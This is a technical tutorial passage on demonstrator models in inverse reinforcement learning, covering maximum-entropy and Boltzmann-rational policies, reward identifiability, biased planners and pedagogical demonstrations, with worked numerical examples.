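Trajectory weighting gives the sure reward a weight of e ≈ 2.72, gambling and winning a weight of ½ × e² ≈ 3.69, and gambling and losing a weight of ½ × 1 = 0.5. The two gambling trajectories together have 4.19 of the total 6.91, or 61%. A program that draws complete trajectories from this distribution would show the demonstrator winning 88% of its gambles, which no real demonstrator could achieve with a fair coin. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the weights only to compute the action probabilities and take the outcome from the environment, so the demonstrator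 gambles 61% of the time and wins half of those gambles.

The preference for gambling comes from a shortcut in the model. The exact version fixes all chance events in advance, applies the exponential weights to each resulting deterministic world, and averages over the worlds. In this example, the probability of gambling is 73% if the coin will win and 27% if it will lose, which averages to 50%. Ziebart and colleagues could not compute this version for large problems, so they assumed that the normalising sum is the same in every world, although here it is 10.1 if the coin wins and 3.7 if it loses.

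The error can be much more serious. If losing subtracts 100 points instead of earning 0, the gamble has an average return of −49, but trajectory weighting still gives it a probability of 58%. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a similar example with a risky shortcut and explains that the model treats the demonstrator as able to choose a lucky outcome for a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. For a fair coin, that penalty is only ln 2, or 0.69 points at β = 1, and the size of the possible loss hardly matters.

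| Second option, compared with a sure reward of 1 (β = 1) | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum-entropy | Trajectory weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with three exits worth 1 each | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Fork with three exits worth 0.5 each | 38% | 65% | 65% |
| Fair coin flip for 2 or 0 | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Fair coin flip for 2 or −100 | almost never | almost never | 58% |

Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart introduced later, corrects how maximum entropy treats chance in the environment. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of the randomness of the demonstrator's choices and the randomness of the environment's responses. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of each choice, given what the demonstrator has seen so far.

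The derivation again starts from matching feature counts, but now maximises the policy's causal entropy. Each feature adds a constraint with its own penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier). Solving for the policy gives exactly the soft Bellman equation, with the penalty weights as the reward function's weights. Learning alternates between solving that equation for the current reward and adjusting the weights as before. When the reward is linear in the features, this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, provided there are enough of them for their transitions to reflect the environment's true probabilities.

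### When the formulas agree

On the walk to the bakery, the only decision is at the front door and every outcome is certain, so all three formulas give the street a probability of 94.7% at β = 1. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies agree whenever the current choice is the last one. Trajectory weighting agrees with them if the outcome is also certain, but one random event, such as the coin flip, is enough to make it differ from the other two.

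In tasks with several steps, the maximum-entropy policy and trajectory weighting agree if the start state is fixed, the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting. The reason is that the probability of each action satisfies

log π(a | s) = β × (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) = β × (r(s, a) + V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s))

When one adds this up along a trajectory, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the rewards and the value of the start state remain:

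log P(trajectory) = β × (return − V_soft(start))

The start value is the same for all trajectories, so each trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × return). In a random environment, the terms do not cancel, because Q_soft contains the average value of the possible next states, and the trajectory contains only one of those states.

Discounting also breaks the equality. Gleave and Toyer keep a version of it by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γ^t, but the results are no longer proper probabilities. In the fork example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the exits give their rewards one step later. The maximum-entropy policy goes to the fork 71% of the time, compared with 73% when trajectories are weighted by their discounted return. The difference is small here, but discounts accumulate in long tasks.

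These conditions affect which inference method suits generated data. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, a popular method for large problems, relies on the trajectory formula. They also note that many of the main results for adversarial IRL, another such method, hold only in deterministic environments. Demonstrations from a grid where moves sometimes fail, like those of Bajgar and colleagues, would violate the assumption of determinism even if the demonstrator followed a maximum-entropy policy exactly.

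### Energy-based policies and soft Q-learning

An energy-based policy gives each action a number, its energy, and makes low-energy actions more likely:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(−E(s, a))

Any policy that gives every action nonzero probability fits the energy-based form, with energy −log π(a | s). The form therefore does not restrict how good the demonstrator is. Setting the energy to −β × Q* gives the Boltzmann-rational policy, and −β × Q_soft gives the maximum-entropy policy. The energies could also come from a network trained to copy a clumsy operator.

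The energy-based form is useful for continuous actions, such as steering angles. A common alternative is a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a Gaussian centred between the two makes steering into the obstacle the most likely action, while an energy-based policy can have a peak on each side. The integral over all actions is again hard to compute, and it is also hard to draw samples from the policy.

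Haarnoja and colleagues addressed this with soft Q-learning, which trains two networks. The first estimates soft Q-values. For each recorded step, the program samples actions at the next state, uses them to estimate the integral in V_soft, and adjusts the network to bring Q_soft(s, a) closer to the reward plus the discounted estimate of V_soft. The second network turns a state and random noise into an action. To train it, the program generates a batch of actions and moves them towards higher soft Q-values while pushing them apart, so that they spread over all the good actions instead of gathering at one peak.

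"Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies" tests soft Q-learning on a point that starts in the middle of a plane with four equally attractive goals around it. The trained policy produced trajectories to all four goals, while DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, settled on one at random. An observer who saw only the DDPG agent would have no evidence that the other three goals were worth anything, but the soft Q-learning trajectories reveal all four.

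Demonstrations recorded this way come from the sampling network, which only approximates the intended distribution. The network also outputs actions without their probabilities, so a researcher who uses exp(β × Q_soft) as the likelihood should first check that the samples match it. When actions have only one or two dimensions, a simple test is to compare a histogram of sampled actions with the formula in a few states.

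A maximum-entropy policy need not have this flexible form either. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, usually represents the policy as a Gaussian. It has the same objective as soft Q-learning, but its demonstrations can look different because a Gaussian cannot represent several peaks.

### When entropy favours the worse branch

A maximum-entropy policy can prefer a worse action, as in the fork with exits worth 0.5, and the effect grows when a task offers many such exits in a row. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain of ten states. In state d, the agent can stop and collect (10 − d)/10, or move on. Moving on from the last state earns 0.5. The best plan is to stop immediately and collect 0.9, since the best later reward is 0.8. But at β = 1, the soft Q-value of moving on is 2.74, because it includes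 a bonus for later chances to stop or continue.

A maximum-entropy demonstrator with β = 1 therefore stops immediately only 14% of the time, compared with 52% for a Boltzmann-rational one. Once β exceeds about 7.2, the maximum-entropy policy also favours stopping. Painter and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature always restores the correct choice, but the temperature needed varies greatly between tasks.

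*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows the same problem with continuous actions. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other number gives −20. A positive first number leads to a bad state, where every action gives −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then pick a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

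With β = 1, the maximum-entropy policy is more likely to choose the bad state. In the good state, the agent must keep its action within an interval of length 0.2, so the soft value is 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61. In the bad state, it can choose any action in an interval of length 2, so the soft value is −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. The bad state's reward is 2 points lower, but its wider interval adds ln 10 = 2.30 points of entropy. After discounting by 0.99, the soft Q-values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad state, so the policy chooses the bad state 57% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational policy with the same β would choose it only 12% of the time.

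In their experiment, SAC did worse than this calculation suggests. Its Gaussian policy converged to the middle of the positive half, so almost every trajectory ended in the bad state. The Gaussians it learned for the second choice also widened the gap between the soft Q-values, which became −1.696 and −0.485. PPO, which they trained without an entropy bonus, learned to enter the good state. More training would not have corrected SAC, because its objective favours the bad state. For this task, the objective would favour the good state if β were above 1.15.

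Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can add states to any task with continuous actions so that the maximum-entropy policy becomes as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the ordinary optimum. This result describes a worst case. In their simulations, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better in three other tasks, where exploration helped. When they made SAC use ordinary Q-values wherever these differed strongly from the soft Q-values, it improved on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which supports their explanation that entropy caused the failures.

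A researcher who uses a SAC agent as the "expert" should therefore measure its return without the entropy bonus. In the toy example, an observer who assumed the agent was maximising reward almost optimally would conclude that the bad state was the better one.

### Axioms behind the softmax

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the softmax and the entropy bonus from conditions on how an agent should choose, which offers a justification for them beyond convenience. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, but Pitis applies this rule only to chance events in the environment. Where the agent itself chooses, the option to choose can have a value of its own. The entropy bonus can therefore raise the soft value of a random choice among three exits, each worth 1, to 2.10, even though averaging would give 1.

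One condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the relative odds of two actions to depend only on the difference between their values and not on the other actions available. The random-replacement demonstrator of the previous section violates this. With two actions and ε = 0.2, it takes the better one nine times as often as the other. If a third action better than both is added, the demonstrator takes the original two equally often.

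IIA leads to the softmax. Let ψ(d) be the odds of one action over another when their values differ by d. With actions a, b and c, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) for all differences. Pitis also requires better actions to be more likely, and the only increasing functions with this property are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above 0.

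The entropy bonus requires a further condition, which Pitis calls Value IIA. The probability of an action may depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. The total value of a set of actions must be the same whatever order they are added in. Together with the requirement that improving an action never lowers the value of the whole set, this fixes the loss from removing an action with probability p at −(1/β) × log(1 − p). At the fork, each exit has a probability of 1/3, so removing one at β = 1 lowers the value by −ln(2/3) = 0.405, which matches the drop from 1 + ln 3 to 1 + ln 2. Adding the actions one at a time gives the formula for V_soft, and averaging over chance events gives the soft Bellman equation.

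Despite its title, the paper justifies the maximum-entropy policy, not the softmax of Q*. In the earlier state with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at β = 1 chooses the middle action 24.5% of the time and the worst one 9%. But if the state's value is its maximum Q-value, removing either action leaves that value unchanged. The two actions then have equal losses but unequal probabilities, which violates Value IIA. Justifying the softmax of Q* requires another argument, such as evidence that real demonstrators plan as if they will make no further mistakes.

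Whether the derivation is convincing depends mostly on Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. He also assumes that choice is valuable, and he offers the conditions as rules for designing agents, not as a description of people. The argument requires at least three actions. With two, any increasing function of the value difference satisfies IIA, so the conditions do not imply the Bradley-Terry formula for pairwise comparisons. They also do not determine β.

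In a discounted task, raising β never lowers the actual return of a maximum-entropy policy. Researchers can therefore vary β to generate demonstrations at several levels of quality, although different values of β may give the same return.

### Duplicate options

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) assumption fails when some options are nearly the same. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other answer 9%, although there are only two distinct answers. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses another colour should not make more people travel by bus.

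The fork raises the same issue across several steps. If its three exits lead to different places, counting them separately is reasonable. If they all lead to the same place, the maximum-entropy policy's 75% is an artefact, and the Boltzmann-rational policy's 50% looks more sensible. But the Boltzmann-rational policy gives 50% only because the exits come up in a later step. If the designer offers all four endings in one step, it also gives each of them 25%. The Boltzmann-rational policy depends on how the designer divides the task into steps, while the maximum-entropy policy depends on how many separate options the designer lists, whichever step they occur in.

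One remedy is the nested logit model, which puts similar actions into groups. It chooses a group first and then an action within the group:

W(group) = (1/β_g) × log Σ_a exp(β_g × Q(a)), summed over the actions in the group

P(group) ∝ exp(μ × W(group))

Here β_g controls choices within a group and μ controls choices between groups. If both are 1, the model is an ordinary softmax and the paraphrases get 91% of the probability. Their share falls to 76% if β_g is raised to 2, and to 56% if β_g is raised to 10. The designer still has to decide which actions to group together. This is easy for three doors to one room but harder for answers that differ in tone or detail.

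A reference policy is another way to handle duplicates. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The best policy is then proportional to π₀(a | s) × exp(β × Q(s, a)), where the Q-values include the later penalties. If π₀ gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of one half, the best policy also gives them one half when all answers are equally good. According to Pitis, researchers use this form to train language models on human feedback.

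The penalty also changes the fork example, because V_soft now contains an average over actions instead of a sum. If π₀ is uniform, three exits worth 1 give the fork a value of exactly 1, and the demonstrator goes there 50% of the time. If the exits are worth 1, 0 and 0, the fork's value falls to 0.45 and its probability to 37%, whereas the entropy bonus would give it a value of 1.55 and a probability of 63%. Inferring a reward from such demonstrations therefore requires knowing π₀ as well as β.

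## Why noisy behaviour can reveal more than optimal behaviour

Suppose an observer is weighing two candidate rewards while watching a demonstrator choose between two actions. Both rewards make the same action best, but the other action is worth 0.1 less under the narrow-gap reward and 0.9 less under the wide-gap reward. An optimal demonstrator always takes the best action under either reward, so the observer learns nothing about which reward is correct. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 5 takes the best action with probability 0.62 under the narrow-gap reward and 0.99 under the wide-gap reward, so the observer can learn from how often it does so.

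A slip, meaning a choice of the worse action, has a probability of 0.378 under the narrow-gap reward and 0.011 under the wide-gap reward, so one slip favours the narrow gap by about 34 to 1. Each correct choice favours the wide gap by 1.6 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by about 100 to 1. A record without mistakes is therefore also informative, as long as the demonstrator could have made some.

The same reasoning recovers the value of bread, which a year of optimal Saturday choices did not reveal. At β = 1, a walker who values bread at 10 stays at home on 0.6% of Saturdays, and one who values it at 6 stays at home on 26%. Over 52 Saturdays, the first walker stays at home 0.3 times on average and the second 13.5 times.

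### Too much noise and too little

Mutual information measures how much the observer can expect to learn. It is the average drop in the entropy of the observer's beliefs after seeing the behaviour. For the two rewards above, each with a prior probability of one half, a single choice removes the following share of the initial uncertainty:

| β | Chance of a slip, gap 0.1 | Chance of a slip, gap 0.9 | Uncertainty removed per choice |
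|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.289 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.378 | 0.011 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.0001 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.00000002 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.007 | practically 0 | 0.3% |

Near β = 0, slips are common, but they occur at almost the same rate under both rewards and so barely distinguish them. At β = 50, a slip would show that the narrow-gap reward is the true one, but even under that reward slips happen only once in about 150 choices, so most short records look optimal. The most informative β for this pair is about 5.5. If both gaps were ten times as large, it would be 0.55. A real task contains gaps of many sizes, so no single β is best for all of them.

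The noise also has to depend on the reward. A demonstrator who replaces 20% of actions with random ones will pick the worse of two actions 10% of the time whether the reward gap between them is 0.1 or 0.9, so these errors give no information about the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about preference pairs. With unlimited data, judges whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula reveal more about the reward than judges who never err, because the error rate shows how far apart two trajectories are in reward. Flawless judges reveal only which trajectory is better, and many other kinds of error would not reveal the distance either.

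*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of uninformative noise. The demonstrator repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts, and the observer sees the choices but not the payouts. One standard strategy pulls machines at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one that paid best. The observer learns which machine that was but cannot tell how bad the others were, because the strategy would have tried them equally often however badly they paid. Strategies that drop a machine sooner when it pays worse do reveal how much worse it is.

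Guo and colleagues also prove that the number of times a demonstrator pulls an inferior machine limits how accurately an observer can estimate its payout. If the demonstrator pulls the machine n times on average, with n at least 1, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n). Halving this limit takes four times as many pulls. For two standard strategies, they built estimators that match the limit apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Greater accuracy for the observer therefore requires the demonstrator to lose more reward.

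### Planners with built-in biases

Random slips are only one way to depart from optimal behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked which departures help an observer who knows the demonstrator's bias exactly. They started from the update that value iteration repeats:

V(s) ← highest, over actions, of the average of r + γV(s′)

Changing one part of this update at a time gave them eight kinds of biased planner, each with a parameter for the strength of the bias:

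| Planner | What changes in the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A softmax-weighted average over actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The planner raises each transition probability to the power n and rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | The planner multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales |
| Prospect bias | Logarithms shrink large gains and losses, and losses count c times |
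| Extremal | The peak reward along the way counts more than the sum |
| Myopic discount | γ is too low |
| Myopic value iteration | The planner stops after h updates |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The planner divides r + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′) |

Their Boltzmann planner uses the weighted average inside the update, so it accounts for its own later mistakes, like Cundy and Filan's self-consistent demonstrator. It therefore differs from a softmax of Q*, which assumes that all later actions are optimal.

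The main experiment used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Every action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. For each planner and strength, the researchers sampled trajectories of 3, 15 and 30 steps and computed the exact posterior over the candidates. They scored the posterior by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. An observer who has seen nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16, and the average improvement on that score is the mutual information.

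Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave better inference than optimal behaviour. The advantage was largest at 30 steps. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann with β = 10. The name "illusion of control" is misleading at n = 0.1, because the planner then treats its possible outcomes as almost equally likely. Prospect bias may have failed because a planner with this bias is optimal for a compressed version of the reward, so its behaviour need not vary more than ordinary optimal behaviour does.

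Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The researchers also chose each planner's best setting from the same results they used to compare the planners, which slightly favours the biased ones. The results therefore show that nearly every kind of bias can help in some amount, but a demonstrator with an arbitrary amount of bias may well be less informative than an optimal one.

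They found much the same in a 5 × 5 gridworld with two reward cells and a hole that subtracts 10 points. If the far cell is worth 4, the optimal planner detours around the hole to reach it, whether the near cell is worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes to the near cell if it is worth 1. The short-sighted planner collects less reward, but its route shows whether the near cell has any value.

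In the driving test, a simulated car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differed in how much weight they put on holding the target speed. Drivers who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead went off the road to overtake when that weight was high enough, and otherwise merged between the two cars. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged under all four rewards.

| Planning horizon | Information gained (at most 1.386) | Cosine similarity of recovered and true weights | Return from the recovered reward (optimum 1) |
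|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

An information gain of 0.696 is almost exactly ln 2, the gain from ruling out half the candidates. The last two columns come from a second inference method, which searches for the single most likely reward. Chan and colleagues started this search at the true weights, so the columns show whether the data kept the method near those weights, but not whether it would have reached them from another starting point.

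They also prove that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. An optimal demonstrator takes the first action whatever θ is, so the mutual information between its policy and θ is zero. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so the policy identifies θ exactly. The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy's exact probabilities. With β = 5 and θ = 3, the demonstrator first chooses the worse action after about three million choices on average, so in practice an observer could not tell θ = 3 from θ = 4 by watching its choices.

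### What no amount of data can settle

Even exact knowledge of a noisy policy leaves some questions about the reward open. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of policy as it was, for a fixed environment, discount factor and β:

| Policy | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same set of best actions in every state |
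| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states, alone or combined |
| Maximum-entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states, alone or combined |

The condition for optimal policies has a precise form. A new reward R₂ keeps the best actions of the old one if there is a function ψ such that, for every state and action,

average of R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ≤ ψ(s)

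with equality exactly for the actions that were best before. The function ψ is then the value of each state under the new reward. Lowering the value of bread from 10 to 6 passes this test, with ψ equal to 1 at home, 3 on the street and 2 in the park. At home, the street gives −2 + 3 = 1, which equals ψ, while the park gives −2 and staying in gives 0.

The condition assumes the most favourable case for optimal demonstrations, in which the demonstrator takes each of the tied best actions some of the time. If the demonstrator always chooses the same one, the observer cannot even be sure of the full set of optimal policies.

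Redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average the same. For example, a fair coin flip might give a reward of 1 either way instead of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Neither noisy policy changes, because Q-values depend on the reward only through its average.

The proof that nothing else escapes a Boltzmann-rational policy is short. If two rewards give the same softmax probabilities at the same β, their Q-values in each state differ by the same amount for every action. Call that amount Φ(s), so that Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s). The best Q-value in each next state then also differs by Φ(s′). Putting this into the formula that computes a reward from its Q-values gives

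average R₂(s, a, s′) = average of R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. The formula fixes only the averages, so the only other freedom is redistribution. The same argument works for maximum-entropy policies, with V_soft in place of the best Q-value.

The two noisy policies leave the same questions open, but an observer must still know which one produced the data. In the fork example at β = 1, a maximum-entropy demonstrator goes to the fork 75% of the time if all exits are worth the same as stopping. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would go that often only if it valued the fork 1.1 points more than stopping.

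The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment it came from. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Either noisy policy therefore determines the whole ranking, while an optimal policy determines only which policies rank highest, except in special cases such as a single state with two actions. On the walk to the bakery, only the noisy walker reveals whether the park ranks above staying in.

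Recorded trajectories from an optimal demonstrator don't show what it would do in the states it avoids. Both noisy policies occasionally take every action, so a long enough record shows their choices in every reachable state. Random replacement hides how much better one action is than another, but it leads the demonstrator into states it would otherwise avoid, where its most frequent action shows which is best.

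### New environments and other kinds of discounting

The guarantee fails once the environment changes. With a fair coin, a flip that pays 2 or 0 is worth the same on average as one that pays 1 either way. If the coin wins 90% of the time, the first flip is worth 1.8 and the second is still worth 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the reward functions that fit the original data disagree as strongly as two reward functions can. The same is true after a change in the discount factor, in any environment where actions affect which state comes next. Both results describe worst cases and assume that rewards can take any value on any transition.

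*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by making narrower assumptions. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the expert follows a maximum-entropy policy with a known temperature. Some combinations of weights still have no effect on behaviour in a given environment, so further demonstrations there cannot reveal them, even though the expert's behaviour is noisy. Adding a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. The paper's algorithm first visits all available environments in turn, then requests demonstrations where they are expected to be most informative about the weights that matter. It learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

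The theorems also assume that demonstrators discount later rewards by γ^t. People seem to discount hyperbolically, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which can make them change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 later as the benefit. At first, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys the membership. It then values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

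The paper proves that, for such agents, behaviour generally does not determine the reward well enough to identify the right optimal policy, even with unlimited data. Chan and colleagues still found a helpful setting for hyperbolic discounting. The two results are compatible because their experiment measured average information about 64 simple candidate rewards, while the proof allows any reward.

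### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator whose policy changes over time can help an observer distinguish even rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated agents that start with all Q-value estimates at zero, choose actions using a softmax of those estimates, and update them after each trajectory. In one test, the four candidate rewards differed only by shaping. Over 500 trajectories, a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator gave no information about which reward was true, as the theorem requires. With a learning agent at β = 5, the observer became practically certain of the true reward.

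Shaping cancels out only once the estimates of all actions in a state include it. After the agent's first try, the estimate for the action it took includes the shaping term and the others are still zero, so its next choice depends on that term. In a simpler example, two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. The agent has no reason to consistently prefer either button, but if it presses the same button again after getting an apple and switches after a banana, it probably likes apples.

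In a 5 × 5 gridworld with 25 candidate rewards, the learning agent was more informative than the fixed agent at β = 2 but less informative at β = 10.

### If the observer does not know the error model

All these gains require the observer to know how the demonstrator errs. If β is the only unknown and is the same in every state, the observer loses just the scale of the reward.

Assuming the wrong kind of error is much worse. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased demonstrators with a Boltzmann model at β = 10, the damage far exceeded any difference between the biases themselves, and the result could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. With 64 candidate rewards, an observer who gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for an observer who keeps the uniform prior. In the gridworld, a short-sighted planner walks to the near reward because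 it cannot see the better one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model attributes this choice to preference and concludes that the near reward is almost as good as the far one.

An approximate model can be enough to avoid this. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength often still gave better inference than the Boltzmann model, as did mistaking one form of myopia for the other. Giles and Chan likewise found that assuming a somewhat different learning rule usually did much less harm than mistaking a learning agent for a fixed one, or the reverse. Observers who made either of those mistakes gave the true reward barely more than its prior probability of 4% after 181 trajectories.

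We can infer nothing about a person's reward from their behaviour unless we assume something about their errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward plus a planner that turns the reward into a policy. Any reward fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that policy. For example, a person who wants bread and plans well behaves exactly like one who hates bread and always picks the worst plan. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because both explanations can fit there too.

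Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations can't be ruled out as contrived, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. "Wants nothing and follows this policy" takes little more description than the policy itself, while a realistic account of human biases takes much more. Their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, which they acknowledge is an open question. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they err, because behaviour alone cannot supply them.

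When a program samples the demonstrations, the researcher can supply those assumptions because the program is the planner. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could gain the same advantage with people by training them to show a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They did not test this, and it would work only if people could keep to the bias they had been taught.

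## Demonstrations chosen to teach rather than to perform

*Showing versus Doing*, which Mark Ho and four co-authors first published in 2016, distinguishes performing a task from teaching it. In its example, a person teaching a beginner to cook chicken might wash their hands in full view and more slowly than they would when just making dinner. This delays the meal but shows that raw meat is a hazard. Teachers choose such inefficiencies for their effect on the observer, unlike Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who make mistakes at random.

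### A model of showing

The model has a doer, an observer and a shower. The doer is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator of the earlier sections, so the probability of trajectory j under reward R is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The observer assumes it is watching a doer and uses Bayes' rule to calculate P_observing(R | j), its belief in R after seeing the trajectory.

The shower knows the true reward and prefers trajectories that would make this observer believe in it:

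P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The parameter α sets how selective the demonstrator is. When α is 0, the demonstrator picks trajectories at random, and when α is very large, the demonstrator always picks the most convincing one.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example that is small enough to calculate. Somebody crosses a park by the pavement or over the grass, and the two routes are equally good if the grass is open to walkers. The observer doesn't know whether it is open and gives each possibility a probability of one half. A doer takes either route half the time if the grass is open, and always takes the pavement if it is closed. If the grass is in fact open, the formulas give:

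| Route | Observer's belief that the grass is open | Doer | Shower, α = 1 | Shower, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 100% | 50% | 75% | 96% |
| Pavement | 33% | 50% | 25% | 4% |

Teaching loses no reward here because both routes are equally good. But the formula for choosing a teaching demonstration does not include the return, so a very wasteful trajectory can count as a good lesson if it would be even less likely under the other rewards. The researchers limited this by considering only trajectories that were below a maximum length and that someone simply doing the task would take with at least some minimum probability.

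Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, made the trade-off explicit. Their teacher plans ahead to maximise a modified reward, which at each step is

R_showing = R + κ × (observer's new belief in the true reward − observer's old belief)

Without discounting, the belief changes add up to the difference between the observer's final and initial beliefs. A teacher with κ = 10 would therefore give up as much as 2 points of return to raise the observer's final belief in the true reward by 20 percentage points.

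### What people do when they teach

*Showing versus Doing* tested the model on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the goal and the other, the teaching group, according to how well a partner who would see only their moves did on the task. Going right and then up leads to the upper right corner, but the first half of that route also fits a goal in the lower right corner. Going up first rules out the lower goal. On the trials where the model predicted that the groups would differ in this way, the teaching group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The teaching group also swerved more often on the way to the lower right corner, which the model had not predicted.

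The second experiment had 58 participants and used reward functions that an observer could apply to a new grid. Reaching a yellow tile earned 10 points, and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles each either were safe or deducted 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. The researchers told the teaching group that another person would watch their moves and then apply what they showed to a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the teacher's bonus.

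Participants who only performed the task took efficient routes. Teachers walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other participants. These loops make sense if the observer treats every step as new evidence, as the model's observer does.

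The researchers then gave both sets of trajectories to a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' trajectories. The result was the same with trajectories generated by the model's doer and shower. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching even if it doesn't model the demonstrator as a teacher.

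However, this experiment provides little evidence about whether people will sacrifice reward to teach, because extra steps carried no penalty and the two groups earned practically the same number of points. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) later deducted a point for each step. Their participants had to show which tiles could carry a player over dangerous ones, although the jump did not always work. Only a model in which demonstrators plan their actions by considering what the observer will infer about their goals predicted how people taught this. In that model, demonstrators sometimes attempt a risky jump because even a failed attempt shows what the tile is for.

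### Giving up reward to instruct a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes reward learning as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Teaching therefore serves the human's own interests whenever the robot's later actions matter more than the demonstration itself.

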